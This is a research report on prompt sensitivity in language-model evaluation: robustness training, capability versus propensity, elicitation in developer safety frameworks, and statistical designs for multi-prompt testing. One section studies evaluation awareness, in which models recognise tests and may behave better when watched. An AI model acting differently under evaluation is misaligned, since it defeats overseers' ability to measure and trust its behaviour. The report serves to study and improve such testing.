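Scores near 98% have little room to rise. GPT-5 missed only about 12 of the 1,037 questions with the minimal prompt, so no other prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.2 points.

The scores could still have fallen, as GPT-5's accuracy did when Ku turned off its thinking, dropping to 95.5%. So the results are good evidence that none of the three prompts seriously harms these models on LSAT questions. QwQ had more room for improvement and its scores barely moved either, although the data established equivalence in only four of its nine comparisons.

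The 2-point limit is generous for models this accurate. A prompt that doubled GPT-5's error rate from 1.2% to 2.4% would still count as equivalent. The strongest models also answered nearly every question correctly and consistently, so few questions were uncertain enough for the prompt to change the answer. The study provides little evidence about questions that these models get right half the time.

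Romanou and colleagues found much larger losses for GPT-5, but they ran it with minimal reasoning and took the worst result from several prompt changes. Reasoning may help a model recover from a misread prompt, and picking the worst result makes the loss look larger. We can't tell how much each contributes without a study that varies the prompt and the amount of reasoning together.

#### Harder tests for newer models

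*CombEval* (2026) tested models on hard counting problems, each with an automatically generated wording and a natural rewrite that software had checked. Average accuracy was similar for the two wordings. But DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than they solved either version considered separately. The newest and strongest models were more consistent.

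Chance could also explain some of this. A model with an 80% chance of solving a problem on each attempt solves it twice in a row only 64% of the time, even with identical wording. The newest models may just be more certain of their answers, but users benefit either way.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) stress-tested four reasoning models and also found that surface changes did little harm. The models did much worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or a problem with an impossible premise. Those changes alter the request itself, so they fall outside prompt sensitivity as this report uses the term, but the results suggest that recent reasoning models have more trouble with a prompt's content than with its form.

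Format constraints may still separate models that otherwise perform similarly. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard maths problems when they could reason freely, but their results diverged sharply when the prompt constrained the output format. Similar scores with one prompt are therefore weak evidence that two models would score similarly with another.

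### Can training remove the problem?

If models are sensitive because they have seen too few ways of asking for the same thing, training on many wordings should help. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 48 datasets and tested it on 11 others with new kinds of task.

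The simplest method used a single template per dataset. Others used several templates and either shuffled them together, put every template for an example into the same batch (the group of examples behind one update to the model), or used one template per batch. Two further methods added a training goal. PPCL penalises a model for giving different probabilities to the answer when the wording changes. CoIN trains the model to represent rewordings of a request similarly and different requests differently.

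The researchers scored replies with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that a reply and the correct answer share in the same order. The table shows their scores, averaged over the four models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst templates' scores as a share of the average score.

| Training method | Average | Best template | Worst template | Gap |
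|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 56.7 | 68.3 | 36.3 | 56% |
| Several templates, shuffled | 59.9 | 68.7 | 41.5 | 45% |
| All templates in one batch | 59.6 | 68.0 | 44.1 | 40% |
| One template per batch | 59.9 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 42% |
| PPCL | 59.0 | 68.4 | 40.9 | 47% |
| CoIN | 58.9 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 43% |

Varied training helped most with the worst templates, raising their scores by 5 to 8 points, but a large gap remained with every method. Sadrieh and Štefánik report a gap of 57% with single-template training and 40% to 47% with methods designed to make models robust.

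The more elaborate methods, CoIN and PPCL, did no better than simply mixing templates. Both partly achieved their extra goals in training, but the benefit didn't carry over well. CoIN made the model's representations of reworded requests much more alike when the input included the correct answer, but not reliably when it included only the prompt, which is all the model has when it starts to reply. PPCL made the Llama models' probabilities more consistent on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones.

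#### Do the templates pull in different directions?

To look for an explanation, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the gradients that different templates produced for the same example. Gradients determine whether training raises or lowers each parameter, and by how much. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model and 64% in the larger one, at least two templates produced gradients that pointed in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that putting all the templates in one batch means that training has to reconcile their competing updates.

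These percentages are less striking than they sound. Every training dataset had at least four templates. If four gradients had nothing in common, at least two would disagree on

$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 87.5\%$$

of the parameters, and the figure would be higher with more templates. So the templates agreed considerably more than chance would predict. Their gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

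The conflict doesn't seem to hurt scores much either. Putting all templates in one batch gave the smallest gap of any method and almost the same average as using one template per batch. It did lower the score with the best template by about 1 point, which is why the researchers prefer to keep the templates in separate batches.

#### How much of the gap comes from scoring?

Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by which of the possible answers each one gave the highest probability. After single-template training, switching from word overlap to this method cut the gap from 53% to 15% for Qwen3 8B and from 87% to 29% for the smallest Llama model. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 33% with word overlap and 36% with probability scoring.

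Hua and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with their probability rule greatly exaggerating sensitivity. The difference may be due to how well the rule fits the template. Each template in Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests came with its own expected answer, while some of Hua and colleagues' templates called for a sentence that the rule may not have allowed for.

A small gap can also mean the model is weak. With the probability rule, Qwen3 8B averaged about 50% on tests where guessing would score roughly 40%, so its scores had little room to fall. The researchers prefer word overlap because it measures what the model writes, but it can also penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. They didn't use a judge, which might have distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with unexpected phrasing.

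Some of the gap is probably also noise, because the researchers picked the best and worst templates separately for each test, and three of the 11 tests had only 56 to 104 questions. Most of the tasks also required a choice between a few fixed answers. The results therefore show that these training methods don't make small models robust to new tasks, but they don't show how well the much larger and more varied training of frontier models works.

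## What does prompt sensitivity mean for finding out what a model can do?

A model that solves a hard problem with even one wording of the prompt has the ability to solve it, but a failure may be due to the wording. This makes it much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, which is a problem for developers who want to rule out dangerous abilities.

### Capability and propensity

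Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, which can involve tools and further training as well as prompting. It is a way to measure capability, or what a model can do when well prompted. Capability differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do when people prompt it in ordinary ways.

Suppose a model does something at a rate *r*(*w*) when the prompt has the wording *w*, and a share *P*(*w*) of users choose that wording. If we consider only prompting, then roughly

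$$\text{capability} = \max_w r(w) \qquad \text{propensity} = \sum_w P(w)\,r(w)$$

A model might write a working program 90% of the time with one wording and 20% with another. If only 5% of users choose the better wording and the rest use the other, the model's capability (its success rate with the better wording) is 90%, but its propensity (its average success rate across users) is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23.5%. If the wording made no difference, the two would be equal and a single prompt could measure both.

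Safety researchers need to know about both a model's capabilities and its propensities. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people, explains that capabilities determine what harm a system could do, while propensities affect how likely the harm is.

### What success and failure show

A success is good evidence of ability only if luck can't explain it and the prompt didn't give away part of the solution. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once in 50 tries. A working program or a valid proof is far more convincing, because random guessing is very unlikely to produce one.

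Failure is harder to interpret. Someone who tested GPT-4's programming only with the JSON prompts from He and colleagues would have missed most of what it could do when prompted in plain text.

Suppose a model can do a task, but only with 2% of the wordings that a tester might choose. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

So more than a third of the time, all 50 tries fail even though the model can do the task. The tester would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

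If a tester tries 50 wordings and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such wordings work. But this limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a model that behaved unsafely when users wrote in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Testers would not have found this by rewording prompts in plain English, however many versions they tried. The document concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

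The tries also need to be independent. Fifty prompts that differ only in punctuation may all fail for the same reason, such as a missing piece of information, so a few very different approaches can be more informative.

An ability that appears with 2% of wordings is of little use to someone who asks once and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, but it is much more useful to someone who can send thousands of prompts and check the results automatically.

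### Choosing the best of many prompts

Trying many prompts can also make a model look better than it is. This happens when a tester runs them all on the same questions and reports the highest score, because that score usually reflects chance as well as the quality of the prompt.

Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and with each of them the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Each prompt's score then has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt appears to score about

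$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59\%$$

This assumes that errors are independent across prompts. In practice, every prompt is tested on the same questions, and a model gets some of them right or wrong whatever the wording. If it always gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong, only the other 20 depend on chance, so the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the best score to about 54%.

A tester can remove this bias by choosing a prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. In the example, the winning prompt would average 50% on the new questions. A prompt that really was better would keep its advantage.

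Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss's average score on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across various prompts and temperatures. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount even when the set-up stayed the same. Reporting only the 80% would probably overstate what the model can do.

### When the answer format hides an ability

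A test that allows only one-word answers can make a model look less capable than it is. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) studies models that give nearly every question the same label. In an invented example, a test has 50 true statements and 50 false ones. The model gives "true" a probability of 90% when the statement is true and 70% when it is false. So it always answers "true" and scores 50%, the same as guessing. If the tester counted the answer as "true" only when the probability of "true" was above 80%, the score would be 100%.

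The paper recommends checking for this pattern before concluding that a model can't reason. Testers can fit a correction on a small set of questions without using the right answers. If accuracy recovers, the answer format was hiding the ability. The recovered accuracy is evidence about capability, not propensity, since an ordinary user without the correction would still get "true" every time.

The format can also raise scores. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that meaningless filler tokens improved some models' accuracy on artificial reasoning tasks by up to 13 points.

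### What developers say about elicitation

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they will look for and manage severe risks from their models. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set an explicit standard for elicitation. For a model that needed full testing, Anthropic had to show that its researchers, with enough resources to estimate what realistic attackers could do, couldn't get sufficiently useful results on dangerous tasks.

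The policy told researchers to test versions of the model without safety training, because that training might hide an ability. They also had to consider what attackers could gain from expert prompting, further training and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safely below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule suits the asymmetry between success and failure, because weak evidence that a model lacks an ability isn't enough to treat it as below the threshold.

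The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer sets a standard for elicitation in its main text. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and regular reports on the results. The policy's changelog mentions an earlier rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic replaced that rule in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the likely efforts of adversaries, because it had found that specific methods can become outdated. The 1% rule was probably easier for outsiders to check, but it measured Anthropic's effort rather than whether the elicitation worked.

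OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists some risk areas for which the company is still developing elicitation techniques. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The commentary objects that the purpose of these tests is to find an upper bound. Both points are reasonable. Prompting can directly establish only a lower bound, so an upper bound also requires an assumption about how much more other people could get out of the model.

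OpenAI calculated one kind of upper bound for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, got 20 wrong and refused 20, its score would be 80%. This corrects for abilities hidden by refusals, but not for those hidden by a poor prompt. It can also exaggerate progress. The commentary attributes the few large improvements in one set of biology results to this adjustment.

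#### How much effort is enough?

A developer's failure to elicit an ability is weak evidence if other people will try harder. Google DeepMind uses its tests to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. But Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that it would be naive to assume attackers will fail just because the company's testers did. To compensate when testing safeguards, they suggest giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

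An attacker who tries more wordings than a tester can be much more likely to find one that works. If 0.1% of wordings work, a tester who tries 50 has about a 5% chance of finding one, while an attacker who tries 2,000 has an 86% chance.

Researchers have not agreed on how much elicitation is enough. Testers should probably continue while extra effort still improves the results, for example if doubling the number of prompts keeps producing new successes. Even if the results level off, a different tool or training method might still do better. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic tried to allow for such gains by asking for informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve results before the next round of tests.

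Published frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median score was 17%. A company that matched the best score any of the companies got on each criterion would get 39%. They also found that phrases such as "may consider" often made it hard to tell what a company had promised. These scores cover much more than elicitation, and they measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

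### Why propensity tests need realistic prompts

How often a model gives overconfident medical advice depends on how people actually ask, including their typos, missing details and casual phrasing. Finding the prompt that produces the best or worst answer doesn't measure that rate, and a neatly formatted exam question may be worded in a way that almost no patient would use.

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes earlier research in which cues that a prompt was a test led to longer explanations, more cautious language or stricter formatting, without necessarily improving performance. These changes may not matter much when measuring capability, but they would distort a measurement of how cautious a model is in ordinary use.

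A wider concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is. But a model that seems to recognise tests may only be responding to their format, such as lettered answer options.

#### Recognising tests or recognising their format?

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context. Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt was a test. But their test prompts usually looked like benchmarks and their real prompts looked like chats, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the format.

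Devbunova therefore used four kinds of prompt with Llama 3.1 8B: ordinary benchmark questions, real chat messages, casual text from a dialogue test, and chat messages that a model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The last two swapped the formats. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the classifier labelled as tests.

| Classifier trained on | Benchmark questions | Casual test text | Real chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
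|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real chats | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first classifier relied entirely on the layout of the chats. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on its output.

The second classifier suggests, with less certainty, that the model also represents whether a prompt is really a test. The casual test text was only the first turn of each dialogue, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection. It may also have recognised the style of the model that rewrote the chats. A chat message turned into a multiple-choice question is arguably a test question, so a careful reader might have labelled it as one too.

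In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did significantly better than chance.

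With Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so these two models had mostly been detecting format. A few models could still recognise tests to some extent when the format didn't help. However, the two studies share a set of prompts, so any flaw in those prompts affects both.

Prompt wording also affected awareness scores. In another test, Nayan and colleagues replaced prompts with neutral paraphrases, which significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. A single awareness score may therefore be as sensitive to the prompt as any other benchmark score.

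Larger models may rely less on format to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to decide whether prompts were tests and to explain why. Formatting or artificial-looking details accounted for over 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% in models with 12 to 14 billion. Most of the larger models' other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

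A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. Singh and Chaudhary measured how much each token contributed to the decision in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one, which suggests that the larger model used more of the context. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers told them to look for tests, so the results don't show how often models look for tests unprompted.

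Removing test-like phrases helps only partly. Singh and Chaudhary had a language model edit 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as tests, and on average the edits changed the label 48% of the time. Rewording alone may have caused some of these changes, since neutral paraphrases also affected the models in Nayan and colleagues' study.

Nayan and colleagues, and Zhuang and Aranguri in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), also found links between how often models comply with harmful requests and either test-like framing or the models' awareness of being tested, but the direction varied.

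### Wording compared with tools, reasoning and training

For recent reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests, small changes in wording usually matter less than the rest of the set-up. Epoch AI found that prompts and temperatures had no significant effect on gpt-oss, but changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents, changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A scaffold includes prompts as well as tools, so some of that difference may come from wording. Epoch AI also warns that prompts can have large effects on complex agent tasks.

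A claim that a model can do something often means that it can do it with particular tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". A test without those tools could miss the ability no matter how good the prompt is.

Reasoning time can also matter more than wording. In Ku's law school test, turning off GPT-5's thinking affected its accuracy far more than changing the prompt did. Technical limits can have the same effect. Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but some hosts allow fewer. Another host didn't receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed equally well at all three reasoning levels. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

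Further training can make a model follow instructions more reliably and refuse less often, probably to a degree that no choice of punctuation can match. But it can also teach the model new abilities. A little training on the answer format probably reveals an ability the model already had, while training on thousands of solved problems may create one. This difference matters to a scientist who wants to know what the original model could do, but less to a developer worried about theft, since a thief could also train the model.

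These comparisons come from different models and tests, so they don't give a general ranking. Wording deserves more attention when the model is small, has had no instruction tuning or must answer in a restrictive format. For a capable reasoning model, a tester with limited time should first make sure the model has suitable tools, enough tokens and a clear task, then try prompts that suggest different ways of solving the problem.

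The best set-up also depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Customising the scaffold for each model makes them harder to compare, and repeatedly adjusting the scaffold to raise the score on one benchmark biases the result in the same way as choosing the best of many prompts.

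## How can an evaluation be designed so that one wording does not decide the result?

Testing a model with several wordings keeps one lucky or unlucky prompt from determining its score, and it doesn't have to take more compute than using a single prompt. The evaluator first has to decide how to summarise the resulting scores.

### Which number to report

Suppose a model scores 40%, 70%, 72%, 74% and 74% with five wordings of the same test. The table shows four ways to summarise these scores.

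| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 66% | How well does the model do across the ways people might ask? |
| Worst | 40% | How badly can an unlucky wording turn out? |
| Best | 74% | How well can the model do if someone chooses the wording carefully? |
| Share of wordings that score at least 70% | 80% | How likely is a wording to be good enough? |

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the average score across wordings for companies presenting a new model, and the best score for developers who will put every input into one fixed template. Those developers should confirm the best score on new questions, because choosing the highest of several scores inflates it. The worst score is biased downward for the same reason, and trying more wordings can lower it but not raise it.

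A percentile doesn't drift in this way. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th for a user with no such experience. The last two are reliable only if the set includes prompts like those that experts and beginners would write. If a language model wrote them all, the 5th percentile may be far from the score a beginner's prompt would get.

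Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score:

$$\text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

On a rhyming task, a small Falcon model scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across instructions. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32, where 0.57 is the gap between its best and average scores. A model that scored 32% with every instruction would get the same combined score, though its average would be almost twice as high. Reporting the best and average scores separately is clearer.

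### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose an evaluator tests *V* wordings on *N* questions and runs each pairing *R* times. The variance of the average score is then

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{VN} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{VNR}$$

The interaction term is there because some wordings suit some questions better than others. This formula is a simplified version of one in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that also has terms for temperature and model choice.

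If a model is right 70% of the time, the variance of a single mark is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. With 500 questions, and ignoring differences between prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.21/500} \approx 2.05 \text{ points}$$

Now suppose that the average scores of different wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points. With one wording, the standard error rises to

$$\sqrt{0.21/500 + 0.03^2} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

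With ten wordings, the prompt term of the variance falls to a tenth and the standard error is about 2.3 points. This assumes that the 500 questions are split randomly among the wordings, 50 to each, so the test still needs only 500 model calls.

If every wording is used with all 500 questions, the interaction and sampling terms shrink too. To see by how much, suppose 0.15 of the 0.21 comes from differences in difficulty, 0.02 from interaction and 0.04 from sampling.

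| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, run once | 500 | 3.6 |
| Ten wordings, 50 questions each | 500 | 2.3 |
| One wording, run ten times | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| Ten wordings, 500 questions each | 5,000 | 2.0 |

Running the same prompt ten times hardly helps, because it only reduces the sampling term. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the standard error with one wording would be 3 points even with 50,000 questions.

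An evaluator who ran one wording ten times might also treat the 5,000 replies as independent and report a standard error of 0.65 points, less than a fifth of the correct figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives methods for avoiding such mistakes, and *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for applying them. *evalci* cites Miller's result that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. It also reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

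*Hidden Measurement Error* shows that collecting more data can make a naive confidence interval less reliable. In a simulation based on Arena data, a judge model chose between two replies in each match. Once the sample reached 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals from one judge and one judging prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The intervals had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

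#### How large is the prompt term?

The 3 points in the example are assumed, and the real figure varies a lot. *Hidden Measurement Error* reports average MMLU scores of 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. In a safety test, wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% and the choice of judge model for 44%.

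The MMLU test originally had a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. The software cut off many of the replies before they reached an answer. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. The paper excludes this prompt because it changed the required answer format. That seems right, but the example shows how one badly matched prompt can dominate the result.

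### Testing many wordings

Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a few hundred instructions for each of 25 tasks, then tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions with each instruction. On 15 of the tasks, they found two acceptable instructions that put the models in mostly opposite orders. In one case, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

These models had at most 15 billion parameters. The researchers required an exact string match on the harder tasks, so scoring rules may explain part of the disagreement. Romanou and colleagues tested six newer Llama and Qwen models and found that a single type of change, such as adding typos, altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly equal models, and each condition had only one run, so it doesn't mean that most rankings are meaningless.

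Human reviewers accepted 90% of the instructions GPT-3.5 wrote for simple language tasks and 84% of those it wrote for harder reasoning tasks. Leaving in the rejected instructions barely changed the model rankings, so Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can skip the manual check. This is reasonable for rankings, since a faulty instruction probably hurts every model, but faulty instructions could still lower the scores themselves.

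For OpenAI's models, which were expensive to test, the researchers drew a random instruction for each question instead of running every instruction on every question. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results, so estimating the average over all the instructions cost about as much as testing 20 of them in full. The estimate gives little information about any particular instruction. Models scored above this average with the benchmark's own instructions in 72.5% of cases, so a published score may overstate how well a model does with other wordings.

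#### Estimating the whole distribution

An average doesn't show how bad the worst wordings are. To find out cheaply, Maia Polo and colleagues use item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Their method, PromptEval, treats each wording as a student. If wording *i* has quality *θ<sub>i</sub>* and question *j* has difficulty *β<sub>j</sub>*, the probability of a correct answer is

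$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

With a wording of quality 1, a model would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 correctly 27% of the time.

The evaluator runs a small share of the possible pairings of wordings and questions, chosen so that each wording and each question appears about equally often. A program then finds the quality of each wording and the difficulty of each question that best fit the results, and uses them to predict the results of the remaining pairings. A wording's estimated score combines its actual results with these predictions, so a wording that happened to get hard questions doesn't look worse than it is. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt, such as its number of colons or line breaks.

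On MMLU, the method accurately estimated percentiles across 100 templates with about as many model calls as running two templates in full. Estimating the median often took only 200 calls per subject, less than 1% of all the template-question pairings. Extreme percentiles were harder to estimate, so an evaluation of the worst 5% of wordings would probably need more calls.

PromptEval assumes that a better wording is better for every question. That can't be quite right, since in Meincke and colleagues' tests "please" helped with some questions and hurt with others. The method can still estimate how well a wording works overall, but it can't reliably predict which questions a model will get wrong with that wording.

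Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on every MMLU subject with each of the 100 templates. Scores on MMLU as a whole varied little between templates, and Llama 3 70B came first with every one. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 points. Some of that gap is probably chance, because an average subject has only about 250 questions and comparing the best and worst of 100 templates exaggerates differences. Still, using one template seems much safer for a large, varied benchmark than for a small, specialised one.

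#### How many replies are enough?

Later work has focused on how to divide a limited number of calls. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends running a small pilot before the main test to estimate each term in the variance formula. In its MMLU experiment, which used a 30-question pilot, the results favoured adding questions first, and prompts only once the questions ran out. With larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt.

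*Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes a method by Lior and colleagues (2025) for calculating how many repeated runs an evaluation needs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) advises evaluators to choose the precision they want and work out the sample size from that, instead of always running a test a fixed number of times, such as 100.

Another option is to keep sampling until the estimate settles. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a model fails a safety test level off after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt. This is enough for common failures, but a rare failure may not appear in 50 replies, in which case the estimate will settle at zero.

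### Comparing replies that have no correct answer

Many requests have no correct answer to score. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore compare the whole range of replies a model gives before and after a change to the prompt. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect the same number of replies to the original prompt and to the changed one.
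2. Turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and calculate how similar the replies are. Comparing the original replies with each other shows how much they vary anyway. Comparing them with the replies to the changed prompt shows whether the change made a difference.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
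4. Shuffle all the replies, split them at random into two equal groups, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

If the change had no effect, it shouldn't matter which prompt a reply came from, so the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

If 19 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real difference, *p* is 0.02.

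Researchers put one of eight roles, such as "Act as a doctor", before a healthcare question. With GPT-4, the four medical roles had effects of 0.20 to 0.25, but none was significant. The effects of "comedian" (0.32) and "NeurIPS reviewer" (0.28), a person who assesses AI research papers, were significant, while those of "child" and "robot from the future" were not. An effect of about 0.2 therefore seems to be little more than noise.

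They then repeated the experiment with prompts of different lengths. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect.

| Prompt length in tokens | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 | 4 |
| 300 | 0 | 4 |
| 400 | 0 | 2 |
| 500 | 0 | 2 |
| 600 | 3 | 2 |
| 700 | 0 | 2 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 | 0 | 0 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the effect of a role is harder to detect in a long prompt. This is plausible, since a four-word instruction is a tiny part of 900 tokens. But the results don't change smoothly with length. At 600 tokens, "medical practitioner" had the largest effect in the experiment (0.45), which suggests that something besides length mattered, such as the text of that prompt. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the role had no effect.

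The result also depends on the embedding model. In another comparison, three of the eight roles had significant effects with one embedding model, and all eight did with each of three others. The test can check whether replies changed by more than chance, but not whether they got better or worse. Advice to "take 5 mg" might also have nearly the same embedding as advice to "take 50 mg".

### Finding realistic wordings

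An average over wordings is only informative if the wordings resemble what people write. Letters and emails are poor guides, because people write differently to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages to a chatbot. A judge model rated the messages to humans 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. There was no significant difference in how informative or clear the messages were.

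The way people word prompts also changes over time. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compares 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with a politeness marker such as "please" fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Fragments and pasted text with no instruction rose from about 8% to 17% of all requests, and from 23.8% to 40.0% of indirect requests, which use neither a command nor a plain question for information.

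The prompts came from chats people chose to share, so they may not be typical. ChatGPT also gained many new users in those two years, so individuals may not have changed how they write. A small sample from a forum where people discuss prompting showed the opposite trends. An evaluator should therefore use recent prompts from the people the test is about, if possible.

The average score also depends on the proportion of each wording in the test. Suppose a model scores 80% with full sentences and 72% with fragments. If 17% of users' requests are fragments, the average in real use is 78.6%, but a test with equal numbers of each would give 76%.

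Copying fragments without their context is also a mistake. More than half of the prompts in Šekrst and Karlić's sample came from later in a conversation. "To English" is a clear request after a discussion of a song's lyrics, but not as the first message.

A model asked to imitate casual users can exaggerate their style. Scoring its rewrites is a good way to check for this. Zhang and Yu had Claude rewrite messages to human agents in the terse style of messages to chatbots, then scored the results. Grammar scores fell by 15.8%, about three times the real difference between the two kinds of message. One polite request for help finding "good flight and hotel options" became "paris next month. flights hotels?", which drops the request for good options.

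### Changing one thing at a time

A realistic mix of prompts shows how much wording matters overall, but not which feature is responsible. To isolate a feature, the evaluator has to change it and keep everything else the same.

| Feature | Possible change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Remove the commas from the instruction | Words, capitals and line breaks |
| Length | Put neutral text before the instruction | The instruction, the question and the distance between them |
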